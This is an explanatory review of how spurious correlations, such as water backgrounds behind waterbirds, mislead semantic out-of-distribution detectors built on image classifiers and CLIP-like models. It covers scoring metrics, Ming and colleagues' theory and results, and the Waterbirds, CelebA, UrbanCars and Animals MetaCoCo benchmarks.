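# Semantic out-of-distribution detection by vision-language models under spurious correlations

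## Semantic anomalies, spurious correlations and the models involved

Semantic out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging images whose object belongs to none of the classes a vision system has to know. For example, a system that sorts images into waterbirds and landbirds should reject a photograph of a boat on a lake. But if most waterbirds in its training photographs had water behind them, the system may have learned to treat water as a sign of waterbirds, and it may then label the boat a waterbird with high confidence. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) starts from this case.

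Spurious correlations also arise outside bird images. *RaVL* (2024), a paper on vision-language models, cites models that recognised collapsed lungs by the chest tubes in the X-ray, and melanomas by the markings that surgeons leave on the skin. An X-ray that shows a chest tube and a disease outside the system's list would pose the same problem as the boat on the lake.

### New classes and new conditions

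Semantic shift introduces a new class, as with the boat. Covariate shift changes how the image looks while the class stays familiar, as with a heron in pen and ink or a gull at night. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as two separate axes. It illustrates semantic shift with a bicycle seen by a system that has no class for bicycles, and covariate shift with a system that has to work at night among familiar objects.

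*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the data with a joint distribution P(X, Y) over images X and labels Y. Covariate shift changes only P(X). Semantic shift changes P(Y) and also P(X), because images of new objects have different pixels. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) states explicitly that covariate shift leaves the distribution of labels given the image unchanged, so a heron drawn in ink is still labelled a heron.

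A change in pixel values is weak evidence of a new class, since dusk also changes them. The size of the change is not a reliable guide either, because semantic anomalies can be very close to normal images in raw pixel values, as *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) points out. For example, a small boat in the middle of a lake and a duck in the same spot make nearly the same picture.

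What counts as an anomaly depends on the system's purpose. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, give the example of a kitchen with a bed in it. The picture is anomalous for a system that classifies rooms, but a system that recognises objects should still identify the bed despite the unusual setting. They argue that an object recogniser is biased if it loses confidence whenever a familiar object appears in a new setting. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions in medical imaging and where privacy is at stake, because users may want the system to reject any input that differs from its training data, including in style. However, most work on OOD detection concerns new classes.

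Robust classification is a related task that is easily confused with OOD detection. Its test images all belong to known classes, and the system has to label them correctly under changed conditions, for instance by labelling a duck in a wood as a waterbird. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that researchers have studied spurious correlations thoroughly in classification and much less in OOD detection. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. A two-class classifier could label every bird correctly on every background and still have only the labels "waterbird" and "landbird" for the boat.

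Closely related tasks go by several names in the literature. In Yang and colleagues' scheme, a model for semantic anomaly detection or novelty detection only has to decide whether an image belongs to one of the known classes. For open-set recognition or OOD detection, it must also correctly classify the images that do. Here, "semantic anomaly" and "semantic OOD image" both mean an image whose object belongs to no known class.

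### Core and spurious features

A core feature is a visible property that makes an object a member of its class, such as the shape of a waterbird's beak. A spurious feature, such as the water behind the bird, is correlated with the class in the training data but doesn't make an object a member of it. Ming and colleagues call these invariant and environmental features, while Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) call them semantic features and nuisances in *Nuisances via Negativa*. In the latter paper's example, the shape of a cow's head is a semantic feature and the grass is a nuisance.

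*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) defines a spurious correlation as a relationship between label and input that is prone to change between training and test. A single training set is not enough to identify such relationships, because every relationship is fixed within it. If a bird's beak and the water in the image both go with the label, for example, knowing to trust the beak requires outside knowledge or a comparison of data from several sources.

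The correlation rate, r, measures how strongly a spurious feature is associated with a class. In the bird experiments of Ming and colleagues, r is the share of waterbirds shown against water, which they set equal to the share of landbirds shown against land. At r = 0.5, the background does not help predict the class. At r = 0.9, a model that used only the background would label 90% of training images correctly, so it could do well in training while learning little about the birds themselves. Images with the usual spurious feature of their class form its majority group, and the rest form its minority group.

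A spurious OOD image shares a spurious feature with a known class but has none of the core features. Some papers call this shared-nuisance OOD. A non-spurious OOD image shares neither kind of feature with the known classes.

| Image | Core features | Background | Kind of image | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on a lake | Waterbird | Usual for waterbirds | In-distribution (ID), majority group | Accept |
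| Duck in a wood | Waterbird | Usual for landbirds | ID, minority group | Accept |
| Boat on a lake | Of no known class | Usual for waterbirds | Spurious OOD | Flag |
| Cat in a living room | Of no known class | Usual for neither | Non-spurious OOD | Flag |

A boat in a boatyard would also be spurious OOD, because land backgrounds are correlated with landbirds. The two middle rows are difficult because a detector that relies on the background is likely to be too confident about the boat and not confident enough about the duck in the wood. Zohrabi and colleagues illustrate both errors on a small artificial data set.

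### Scores, thresholds and two measures of error

A detector gives each image a score, which should be high for ID images and low for OOD images. It accepts images that score at or above a threshold and flags those that score below it. Ming and colleagues describe the usual practice of setting the threshold so that the detector accepts a high fraction of ID images, say 95%.

Suppose four bird photographs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and four photographs of other things score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The bird photograph that scores 0.4 is the duck in the wood, and the other photograph that scores 0.6 is the boat on the lake.

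AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. Four ID and four OOD images make 16 pairs. The detector orders all of them correctly except the duck in the wood (0.4) against the boat (0.6), so the AUROC is 15/16, or 93.75%.

The name refers to the area under a curve, which equals the same number. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold falls. Here the detector accepts three birds first, then the boat, then the last bird, then the remaining OOD images, so the area is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.9375. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%, and a value below 50% means that OOD images tend to score higher than ID images.

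FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. These count as false positives because the convention treats ID as the positive class. With only four birds, accepting at least 95% means accepting all four, which puts the threshold at 0.4. At that threshold the detector accepts the boat and rejects the other three OOD images, so FPR95 is 25%.

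The same mistake can affect the two measures differently. If the duck in the wood had scored 0.05 instead of 0.4, it would have scored below all four OOD images, and the AUROC would have dropped to 12/16, or 75%. FPR95 would have risen to 100%, since a threshold low enough to accept that duck would also accept every OOD image. So a bad FPR95 can come from low scores for minority-group birds as well as from high scores for boats.

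Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common anomalies are, so both can make a detector look better than it is. For example, a detector with an FPR95 of 25% flags 50 of 1,000 birds and 15 of 20 anomalies, so more than three quarters of its alarms are false. Ahmed and Courville therefore replaced AUROC with average precision, which accounts for how many of the flagged images are anomalies.

### Image classifiers and contrastive vision-language models

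Ming and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on birds. This image classifier learns a fixed list of classes from labelled images. Much recent work starts instead from a contrastive vision-language model. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* that CLIP is by far the most widely used vision-language model in research on OOD detection.

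CLIP has two encoders, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a piece of text into a vector with the same number of dimensions. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors, called their cosine similarity, measures how well the image and text match. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The training data are 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text. At each step the model receives a batch of image-text pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every text. A batch of three pairs gives nine similarities, three for true pairs and six for mismatches. Training raises the three and lowers the six, which is why it is called "contrastive". The data don't mark which part of an image the text refers to, so for "a duck on the pond", both the duck and the pond can help match the image to its text.

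To classify an image, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and compares the image vector with each text vector. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, give the formula for the probability of class k out of K:

$$p(y_k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(v, t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\cos(v, t_j)/\tau)}$$

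Here v is the image vector, t_k is the text vector for class k, and τ is a scaling factor called the temperature. A small τ magnifies small differences in similarity. In an invented example, an image has similarity 0.28 to "waterbird" and 0.25 to "landbird", and τ is 0.01. The difference becomes 0.03/0.01 = 3, so the odds are e³, or about 20 to 1, and "waterbird" gets a probability of about 95%. The probabilities of the listed classes always add up to one, so they are divided between "waterbird" and "landbird" even for the boat. To flag the boat, a detector also needs a score and a threshold.

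This procedure is "zero-shot" because it uses the names of the classes but no labelled photographs of birds. In *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) call the zero-shot detection abilities of such models remarkable, but add that researchers do not yet fully understand why zero-shot detection works or how robust it is. SigLIP, a model related to CLIP, replaces CLIP's softmax (the division by the sum over all classes) with a sigmoid. Miyai and colleagues warn that detectors that rely on softmax outputs cannot be applied directly to SigLIP.

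Multimodal language models, such as GPT-4V and LLaVA, take an image and a question as input and answer in text.

### Three places where a spurious correlation can enter

A detector built on a pre-trained encoder has up to three possible sources of spurious correlation, whereas a classifier trained from scratch on bird photographs has only one, the photographs.

Spurious correlations can first enter a vision-language model through the web-scale collection of image-text pairs used for pre-training. If pictures of ducks on the web mostly show ponds too, the vector for the word "duck" may end up close to the vectors of pond scenes before anyone has assembled a bird data set. The CLIP paper argues that a zero-shot model should not be able to exploit correlations that hold only in a data set it never trained on. A footnote adds that the model can still exploit correlations that its pre-training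 data and the test data share. The correlation between ducks and water seems likely to be one of these.

It is hard to say how often vision-language models learn spurious correlations from web data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) hypothesizes that such correlations survive large-scale pre-training and harm large vision-language models. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes vision-language models as still prone to them and offers a way to search for them without first fixing a classification task. This is useful because users do not know in advance which associations a model has learned from the web, where nobody sets r as an experimenter can in a bird data set.

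A correlation can also come from the labelled images used to build a detector on a frozen encoder, one that receives no further training. A common design averages the image vectors of each class into a prototype and scores a new image by its distance to the nearest prototype. At r = 0.9, the waterbird prototype is 0.9 times the average vector of waterbirds on water plus 0.1 times the average vector of waterbirds on land. To the extent that the encoder encodes background, this shifts the prototype towards water, and the boat on the lake is closer to it than it should be. Because the encoder itself has not changed, a more balanced set of labelled images would correct the shift.

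A detector that works from class names alone does not use the bird photographs in the training set, and Zohrabi and colleagues conclude that correlations in that set are not meaningful for zero-shot methods. This is right about the bird photographs, but it does not rule out an effect from spurious correlations in the image-text pairs used for pre-training.

In a related result, the CLIP paper reports that fitting a classifier to CLIP's frozen image vectors on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, increased accuracy on ImageNet but slightly reduced robustness on other versions of the task. This is consistent with the classifier having learned regularities peculiar to ImageNet. However, the result concerns accuracy on known classes and does not isolate any one spurious feature.

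The last place the correlation can enter is the set of images used to adapt the model. Fine-tuning continues training the encoder, for example on bird photographs. If r is high, the background helps to predict the label, and training may strengthen the parts of the vector that encode the background. More careful averaging afterwards may not undo this, because the vectors of ducks and boats on the same lake may already have moved closer together. Zohrabi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Waterbirds, a test collection of birds on artificially matched backgrounds, generally worsened the detection of spurious OOD images. They tested the image classifiers ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, so the finding suggests a risk for vision-language models but does not show that they are affected in the same way.

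Prompt learning, as Li and colleagues describe, replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors learned from labelled images. Those images shape the text vector of each class, so if waterbirds mostly appear against water in them, the vector for "waterbird" can shift towards water even though both encoders stay frozen.

A single detector can pick up spurious correlations from its pre-training data, its fine-tuning data and its prototypes. Suppose someone fine-tunes CLIP on bird photographs and then averages the new vectors of the same photographs into prototypes. Lowering r from 0.9 to 0.5 in those photographs removes the link between water and waterbirds from both the fine-tuning and the prototypes, but does not change the web pairs used in pre-training. If the detector still accepts the boat as in-distribution, the cause may be the pre-training data, or the encoder may not separate boats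 from birds well.

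## How a correlation in the training data misleads a detector

Ming and colleagues argued mathematically that a classifier can learn to treat water as evidence of waterbirds even when training is designed to prevent this. They also measured how well detectors work at different correlation rates on images of birds, faces and digits. All their models were ResNet-18 image classifiers, so they did not test vision-language models.

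### A model of images with two kinds of feature

In their data model, an image x is a function of two sets of hidden quantities:

$$x = \tau(z_{\text{inv}}, z_e)$$

Here z_inv stands for the core features, z_e for the environmental features such as the background, and τ for the process that turns them into pixels. The boat on the lake combines a familiar z_e with a z_inv from a class outside the list.

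The theory needs more specific assumptions. There are two classes, y = 1 for waterbirds and y = −1 for landbirds, and a share η of the birds are waterbirds. Both sets of features follow Gaussian distributions:

$$z_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_{\text{inv}},\ \sigma_{\text{inv}}^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The core features of waterbirds scatter around μ_inv and those of landbirds around −μ_inv in every environment, while μ_e and σ_e differ between environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) introduced this setup in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* to study whether training on several environments teaches a classifier to ignore features that vary between them.

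An environment in this theory can be thought of as a source of photographs, such as one nature reserve's archive, with a particular correlation between backgrounds and birds. In the experiments, "environment" means the background itself, water or land, so the theory and the experiments do not match exactly.

Under these assumptions, if a feature has mean μ for waterbirds, mean −μ for landbirds and variance σ² for both, then observing the value z adds 2μz/σ² to the log-odds that the bird is a waterbird. The best linear classifier therefore gives the feature a weight of 2μ/σ². The same formula applies to features of the background and features of the bird, so a classifier trained for accuracy in a single environment will use the background whenever it helps to predict the label.

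### A shortcut that looks invariant

One remedy is to train on several environments and keep only the features whose best weight is the same in all of them. Core features pass this test, but a combination of background features can pass it too (Lemma 2 in Ming and colleagues' paper).

The lemma has two conditions. The number of environments, E, must be no larger than the number of environmental dimensions, d_e, and the vectors μ_e must be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Then there is a direction p, of length one, and a positive number β such that

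$$\frac{p \cdot \mu_e}{\sigma_e^2} = \beta \quad \text{for every environment } e$$

The projection p·z_e reduces the background to one number, and the best weight for that number is 2β in every environment. Such a direction p exists because each environment contributes one linear equation and p has d_e unknown components, at least as many as there are equations. Rescaling the solution to length one then determines β.

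Here is an invented example with two reserves and two background measurements, blueness and ripples.

| | Average background of waterbirds (blueness, ripples) | Variance | Best weight for blueness | Best weight for ripples | Best weight for 0.6 × blueness + 0.8 × ripples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve A | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reserve B | (0, 2.5) | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 |

Landbirds have the opposite averages. Neither measurement looks invariant by itself, because its best weight changes between reserves. But the combination p = (0.6, 0.8) has an average and variance of 1 in reserve A, and an average and variance of 2 in reserve B. Its best weight is 2 in both, so β = 1, and a training method that selects for stable weights has no basis for rejecting it.

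Training can favor a shortcut, such as the background, because a classifier that uses it along with the core features has more information than one that uses the core features alone, and so makes fewer errors in every training environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues also proved that a classifier based only on backgrounds can beat one based only on core features. When the classes are equally common, this happens wherever the background features have a higher ratio of mean to standard deviation than the core features.

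If τ is linear and the number of training environments, E, is larger than d_e, then under mild conditions the shortcut no longer exists. But backgrounds vary in many ways, and few data sets come from that many distinct sources. Rosenfeld and colleagues found no comparable threshold for non-linear τ. They constructed a classifier that ignores the background on almost all the training data but uses it in environments unlike those seen in training.

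### How the boat gets its confidence

Theorem 1 applies this shortcut to an OOD image. Suppose the object in the image has features at right angles to μ_inv, so that nothing about it favours either class. The core features then add nothing to the log-odds, and the probability of "waterbird" depends only on the background:

$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \text{sigmoid}\left(2\beta\, p \cdot z_e + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)$$

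The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−a)), turns log-odds a into a probability. When the classes are equally common (η = 0.5), the last term is zero, and with β = 1 the formula becomes sigmoid(2 p·z_e). A boat has no core feature, but if its background has a projection of 2.30, it is classified as a waterbird with sigmoid(4.60), or 99%, confidence. At a projection of −2.30, it would be classified as a landbird with 99% confidence.

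A duck in a wood can easily get a lower top probability than the boat. If its core features add 4 to the log-odds and the woodland, with a projection of −1, subtracts 2, the total is 2, which gives a probability of 88%. The classifier labels the duck correctly, but the boat scores higher, so no threshold on this probability can accept the duck and flag the boat. A classifier that used only core features would give the boat 50%, the lowest top probability possible with two classes.

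This theorem covers a linear classifier with two classes and Gaussian features, and it proves only that misleading inputs exist. The same formula also guarantees that there are OOD images that get exactly 50% confidence and are easy to flag. The frequency of misleading images depends on the backgrounds. In the invented reserves above, about one in ten waterbird backgrounds in reserve A has a projection of 2.30 or more, compared with about four in ten in reserve B.

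Shared backgrounds may be common in practice. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a training method on the observation that OOD images generally have background regions similar to those in ID images. However, a shared background misleads a classifier only if the classifier has linked that background to a class.

### Five scores from one classifier

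The theorem is about class probabilities, but a detector can compute its score in other ways. A ResNet-18 turns an image into a vector of 512 features. A final linear layer turns those features into one number per class, the logits, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Ming and colleagues compared five scores that work on an already trained classifier. The first three in this list use the logits, and the other two use features.

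- **Maximum softmax probability** is the probability of the most likely class.
- **ODIN** also ends with the top probability, but first divides the logits by a large temperature and changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises that probability. The change tends to help ID images more than OOD images.
- **Energy** is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. It keeps information that softmax discards. For example, logits of (5, 2) and (1, −2) both give a top probability of 95%, because softmax depends only on the difference, but their energy scores are 5.05 and 1.05. (The sign here follows the convention that higher means more likely to be ID.)
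- **Mahalanobis distance** compares the image's features with the average features of each class and takes the distance to the nearest one. It measures distance relative to how much the training features vary. A deviation of 3 counts as 1 in a direction where the standard deviation is 3, and as 6 where the standard deviation is 0.5. The detector flags images that are far from every class.
- **Gram matrices** record how strongly each pair of feature channels in a layer responds together. The detector stores the range of these values for the training images of each class, and a new image loses score for every value outside the range for its predicted class.

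### What happens as the correlation rises

The first experiments used the energy score and varied r. For Waterbirds, the spurious OOD images were scenes of land and water from Places, a collection of scene photographs. The non-spurious images came from SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, and from two scene collections, LSUN and iSUN.

In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the class was correlated with gender rather than background. The classes were grey hair and other hair, and 82.9% of the grey-haired people in the training set were men. The spurious OOD images showed bald men, who share the gender of most of the grey-haired group but have no hair to classify.

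In ColorMNIST, the classes were the handwritten digits 0 and 1 on coloured backgrounds, and the spurious OOD images were other digits on the same colours. Each class had two usual colours, and the paper gives r for each colour separately. The table below adds the two values so that r means the same thing throughout. The non-spurious figures are averages over three test sets.

| Training data | r | FPR95, spurious OOD | FPR95, non-spurious OOD |
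|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.5 | 59.89% | 19.20% |
| Waterbirds | 0.7 | 74.22% | 37.35% |
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | 74.39% | 51.32% |
| CelebA | 0.7 | 70.18% | 12.05% |
| CelebA | about 0.8 | 71.28% | 13.94% |
| ColorMNIST | 0.5 | 5.40% | 0.17% |
| ColorMNIST | 0.7 | 13.50% | 0.44% |
| ColorMNIST | 0.9 | 30.45% | 7.65% |

Spurious OOD images were harder to detect than non-spurious ones in every row, and errors rose with r on all three data sets, but the evidence for an effect of r is uneven. Each figure is an average of four training runs. On Waterbirds, the spurious FPR95 rose from 59.89% to 74.39%, which is only slightly more than the standard deviation of 12 to 13 points between runs, and nearly all of the rise had happened by r = 0.7. On CelebA, the rise of about one point is well within the variation between runs. The result is clearest on ColorMNIST, where the increase was 25 points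 and the standard deviation was at most about 10.

On Waterbirds, the detector still accepted about 60% of the land and water scenes at r = 0.5, where the background carries no information about the label. So a correlation between background and class cannot be the only reason these images are hard. They may also be hard because they look like the training photographs with the bird removed. On ColorMNIST, the detector accepted only 5.40% at r = 0.5, so the correlation seems to cause most of the difficulty there.

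Non-spurious errors on Waterbirds rose by 32 points, more than twice the rise in spurious errors. A shared background cannot explain why a detector accepts more photographs of house numbers. One possible cause is that minority-group birds score lower as r rises, which would lower the threshold for every kind of OOD image.

The classifiers' labels are more direct evidence that they used the background. On average, they labeled 93.9% of the OOD images with water as waterbirds and 80.7% of those with land as landbirds. They also assigned 86.5% of the bald men to the grey-haired class. A classifier with two labels has to pick one, but its choices would be unlikely to follow the spurious feature so closely if it ignored that feature.

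Zohrabi and colleagues later repeated the comparison on Waterbirds with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 generally worsened detection of spurious OOD images too, and it hurt scores based on the classifier's outputs more than scores based on features.

### Features help, but mostly with the easier images

Ming and colleagues compared all five scores at a single, fairly high correlation rate for each data set: 0.7 for Waterbirds, about 0.8 for CelebA and, counting both colours, 0.9 for ColorMNIST. These are the FPR95 figures, with spurious OOD first and non-spurious OOD second in each cell:

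| Score | Waterbirds | CelebA | ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 74.68% / 47.53% | 83.70% / 22.60% | 42.99% / 3.15% |
| ODIN | 77.25% / 34.06% | 81.07% / 11.49% | 38.06% / 1.88% |
| Energy | 74.22% / 37.35% | 71.28% / 13.94% | 30.45% / 7.65% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.35% / 0.80% | 78.75% / 2.33% | 14.97% / 0.04% |
| Gram matrices | 58.25% / 0.65% | 81.21% / 3.11% | 4.33% / 0.05% |

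On Waterbirds, switching from maximum softmax probability to Mahalanobis distance reduced the error rate on non-spurious images from 47.53% to 0.80%, but lowered the error rate on spurious images by only about five points, to 69.35%.

This is likely because the two logits keep only the information in the features that helps to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and discard the rest. A house number can differ from both kinds of bird in hundreds of other ways, which a distance in feature space can pick up. An empty lake differs from the training images in far fewer ways, mainly in the missing bird, and a feature-based score can detect this only if the classifier has learned features that clearly reflect whether a bird is present.

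Plots of the CelebA features are consistent with this. The house numbers clustered well away from the faces, while the bald men lay between the two hair classes and partly overlapped them.

In the paper's table, Gram matrices have a lower FPR95 on spurious OOD images than Mahalanobis distance, both on Waterbirds (58.25%) and, by a wide margin, on ColorMNIST (4.33% against 14.97%). Yet the paper describes Mahalanobis distance as giving the largest improvement on such images. The version published at the AAAI conference omits the Gram matrix results from the table, and Mahalanobis distance has the lowest spurious FPR95 of the four remaining scores on those two data sets.

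The results on CelebA follow neither pattern. Energy had the lowest spurious FPR95, but Mahalanobis distance had the highest AUROC, at 83.12% against 82.04% for energy. Gram matrices had an AUROC of only 68.58%. No score was best on spurious OOD images across all three data sets.

All three tasks also have only two classes, which may inflate the performance of the feature-based scores. Zohrabi and colleagues compared scores on spurious OOD images with a ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 90.2%, against 62.3% for maximum softmax probability. Maximum softmax probability did better with 24 animal classes, at 79.7% against 62.9%, and with 100 ImageNet classes, at 83.1% against 58.4%. More classes mean more logits, so the outputs retain more of what the features contain. The distances may also be harder to estimate well for many classes.

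### Training for invariance barely helped

If the shortcut argument is right, training methods that look for invariance across environments should not solve the problem. Ming and colleagues tested five of them in an appendix:

- Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.
- Group distributionally robust optimization (GDRO) minimizes the loss on whichever group is doing worst, which is often a minority group.
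- Risk extrapolation (REx) penalizes differences in loss between environments.
- DANN and CDANN train the features so that a second network cannot tell which environment an image came from.

On CelebA, ordinary training gave a spurious FPR95 of 71.28%, and the five methods ranged from 68.77% to 72.43%. On Waterbirds at r = 0.7, ordinary training gave 74.22%, and the five ranged from 70.79% to 73.83%. GDRO did best on both, but its gains of 2.5 and 3.4 points were smaller than the variation between its runs. All the Waterbirds classifiers labelled more than 96% of ID birds correctly, yet their detectors accepted over 70% of the spurious OOD images as ID.

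These results fit the theory, and the paper presents them as support for it. With only two environments and many ways for a background to vary, the condition E ≤ d_e almost certainly holds. But the experiment does not show that the networks had learned a direction like p. The methods may have failed to produce invariant features for a more ordinary reason, since they often do no better than ordinary training at classifying known objects in new conditions. The failure also does not extend to every kind of training. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2023) reports substantially better detection with a method that breaks the link between a known spurious feature and the label.

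### From image classifiers to a frozen vision-language encoder

The central step of the argument needs only a linear decision on top of some features, and CLIP's zero-shot procedure makes one. With image and text vectors of length one, the log-odds of "waterbird" over "landbird" for an image vector v are

$$\frac{v \cdot (t_{\text{waterbird}} - t_{\text{landbird}})}{\tau}$$

where τ is now CLIP's temperature. If the difference between the two text vectors points partly in the direction that encodes water, then water raises the probability of "waterbird" for any image, including the boat. However, these weights come from pre-training and not from the bird photographs, so the rise in errors with r that Ming and colleagues measured on ResNet-18 cannot recur in this form. Lemma 2 does not apply directly either, because nobody chose the text vectors to be optimal across a set of labelled environments.

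The one direct comparison on the bird task is encouraging for frozen encoders. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, tested CLIP on spurious OOD images for Waterbirds. Matching images to class names gave an FPR95 of 5.87%, and Mahalanobis distance on CLIP's image features gave 2.21%. Both are far below the 69.35% from Mahalanobis distance with a ResNet-18 at r = 0.7. The two models differ in architecture, size and pre-training data, and the ResNet-18 was also trained on the birds, so it is unclear which of these differences explains the gap.

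The same experiment suggests that fine-tuning can bring the old problem back. After fine-tuning on Waterbirds, maximum softmax probability gave an FPR95 of 39.57%. In its ImageNet experiments, the paper fine-tuned by training a linear layer on CLIP's frozen image features. If it did the same for Waterbirds, the encoder never changed, and the extra errors came from the new layer and the score computed from it. That would be close to the situation in Theorem 1, because a linear classifier would have learned its weights from photographs in which water and waterbirds went together. Mahalanobis distance also relies on labelled training photographs, yet it accepted only 2.21% of the same OOD images, so correlated photographs do not necessarily ruin a detector built on a frozen encoder.

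## The test sets and why published figures disagree

The OOD images in the Waterbirds test are scenes of land and water with no object added, so CLIP's low error rates on it do not show that it would flag the boat on the lake. Researchers use four other tests of spurious OOD detection, and the five differ in what is removed from a familiar image and what, if anything, replaces it.

| Test | Known classes | Spurious feature | Correlation rate | OOD images |
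|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird, landbird | Water or land background | Set by the experimenter, from 0.5 to 0.9 | Land and water scenes without a bird |
| CelebA, grey-hair version | Grey hair, other hair | Gender | 0.7 or about 0.8 | Bald men |
| CelebA, blond-hair version | Blond hair, other hair | Gender | 0.5 or 0.9 | Bald men |
| UrbanCars | Urban car, country car | Background, and an object beside the car | 0.95 for each feature | Background and object without a car |
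| Animals MetaCoCo | 24 kinds of animal | Eight kinds of background | Not set | Two other kinds of animal |
| Spurious ImageNet | 100 ImageNet classes | Various, such as bird feeders and graffiti | Not set | The spurious feature without the object |

### Birds and cars pasted onto backgrounds

Waterbirds images show birds from CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, pasted onto scenes from Places, so an experimenter can set r by choosing which scene goes behind which bird. Zohrabi and colleagues used 4,795 training images both at r = 0.5 and at r = 0.9, and kept the size of each class nearly the same, but the smallest group still shrank from 544 images to 111. With a fixed total, a stronger correlation always means fewer examples of the unusual combination, so a rise in errors could come from either the stronger correlation or the shortage of examples.

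The OOD images also come from Places, so a detector cannot succeed just by detecting a different camera or picture size, as it might if the OOD images were house numbers. But every ID image is a composite and the OOD images are ordinary photographs, so a detector might tell them apart by traces of the pasting rather than by whether there is a bird.

The test also departs from the definition it is based on, which calls for an object from an unknown class, such as the boat. For their 2021 experiment, Ming and colleagues took only "a subset of images of land and water" from Places. A lake scene in that subset may include a boat, but it doesn't have to. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) makes the difference explicit by writing the empty set where the definition has an object.

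Later papers have repeated the boat example as if it described the data. Ming and colleagues wrote in their 2022 paper on CLIP that the OOD images show, for example, "a boat rather than a bird", although they reused the Places scenes from the year before. *What If the Input is Expanded in OOD Detection?* (2024) has the same phrase. A reader of either paper could easily conclude that CLIP had successfully detected images of boats as OOD.

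In UrbanCars, as Zohrabi and colleagues describe it, each training image has a car, a background from Places and a second object to the right of the car. The background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. Of 3,996 country cars, 3,606 have both a country background and a country object, and only 10 have neither.

The OOD images leave out the car. One version shows only the background, and the other shows the background with the second object. Zohrabi and colleagues reported results on the version with the object because it was harder. Every OOD image in that version also contains a pasted object, so traces of pasting are a less useful clue than on Waterbirds.

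On this test, maximum softmax probability on a ResNet-50 image classifier had an AUROC of 38.5%, well below chance. The classifier therefore tended to make more confident predictions for scenes without cars than for real cars, as expected from the shortcut argument.

But objects like the second one appeared next to cars throughout training, so they are not new to the detector. UrbanCars therefore tests whether a detector can flag that the car is missing, but not how it responds to an unfamiliar object in the car's place.

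### Faces, animals and bird feeders

CelebA consists of real photographs, and its OOD images come from the same collection as its ID images. Two versions of the test are in use, and results on one are weak evidence about the other. Ming and colleagues used grey hair against other hair, and Zohrabi and colleagues used blond hair against other hair. At r = 0.9, the training set for the blond version had 2,474 blond women and 296 blond men, with roughly the reverse among people with other hair.

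Both versions use bald men as OOD images. Being male is spuriously correlated with "grey hair" in the grey-hair version, which is plainly wrong for a bald man, but with "not blond" in the blond-hair version, which is arguably true of him. Because "not blond" is defined only by what it excludes, it is less clear that a detector makes a mistake when it accepts a bald man as in-distribution.

The published AUROC for the energy score is 82.04% on the grey-hair version and 45.4% on the blond-hair version. The first figure comes from a ResNet-18 trained on the faces at r of about 0.8, and the second from a frozen ResNet-50 at a higher r. Because the network, its training and r all differ along with the hair colour, the gap cannot be attributed to hair colour.

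On the blond-hair version, the best of twelve methods that Zohrabi and colleagues compared on the frozen ResNet-50 reached only 61.6%. Their own method and nearest-neighbour distance, the two best on average, both did better on CelebA with a small part of the training set than with all of it. They also point out that CelebA is known for label errors. Poor results on this test may therefore be due to the data as much as to the detectors.

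Zohrabi and colleagues put together Animals MetaCoCo from an existing collection. It is the only one of the five test sets whose OOD images systematically show a new object of the same general kind on a familiar background. It has 31,625 photographs of 26 kinds of animal in eight settings, such as grass, snow and water. In each round, two kinds of animal are OOD and the other 24 are ID. For example, when cats are held out and dogs are not, a cat on grass is OOD and a dog on grass is ID.

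Its correlations are much weaker than those in the pasted tests. The paper's introductory illustration links wolves with snow, but only 151 of the 1,104 wolves in the collection (14%) are on snow, fewer than on grass. That is still about twice the share of snow in the whole collection, so snow is somewhat predictive of wolves. The correlation is stronger for dolphins, 77% of which are in water. Zohrabi and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations may be weaker than in the artificial data.

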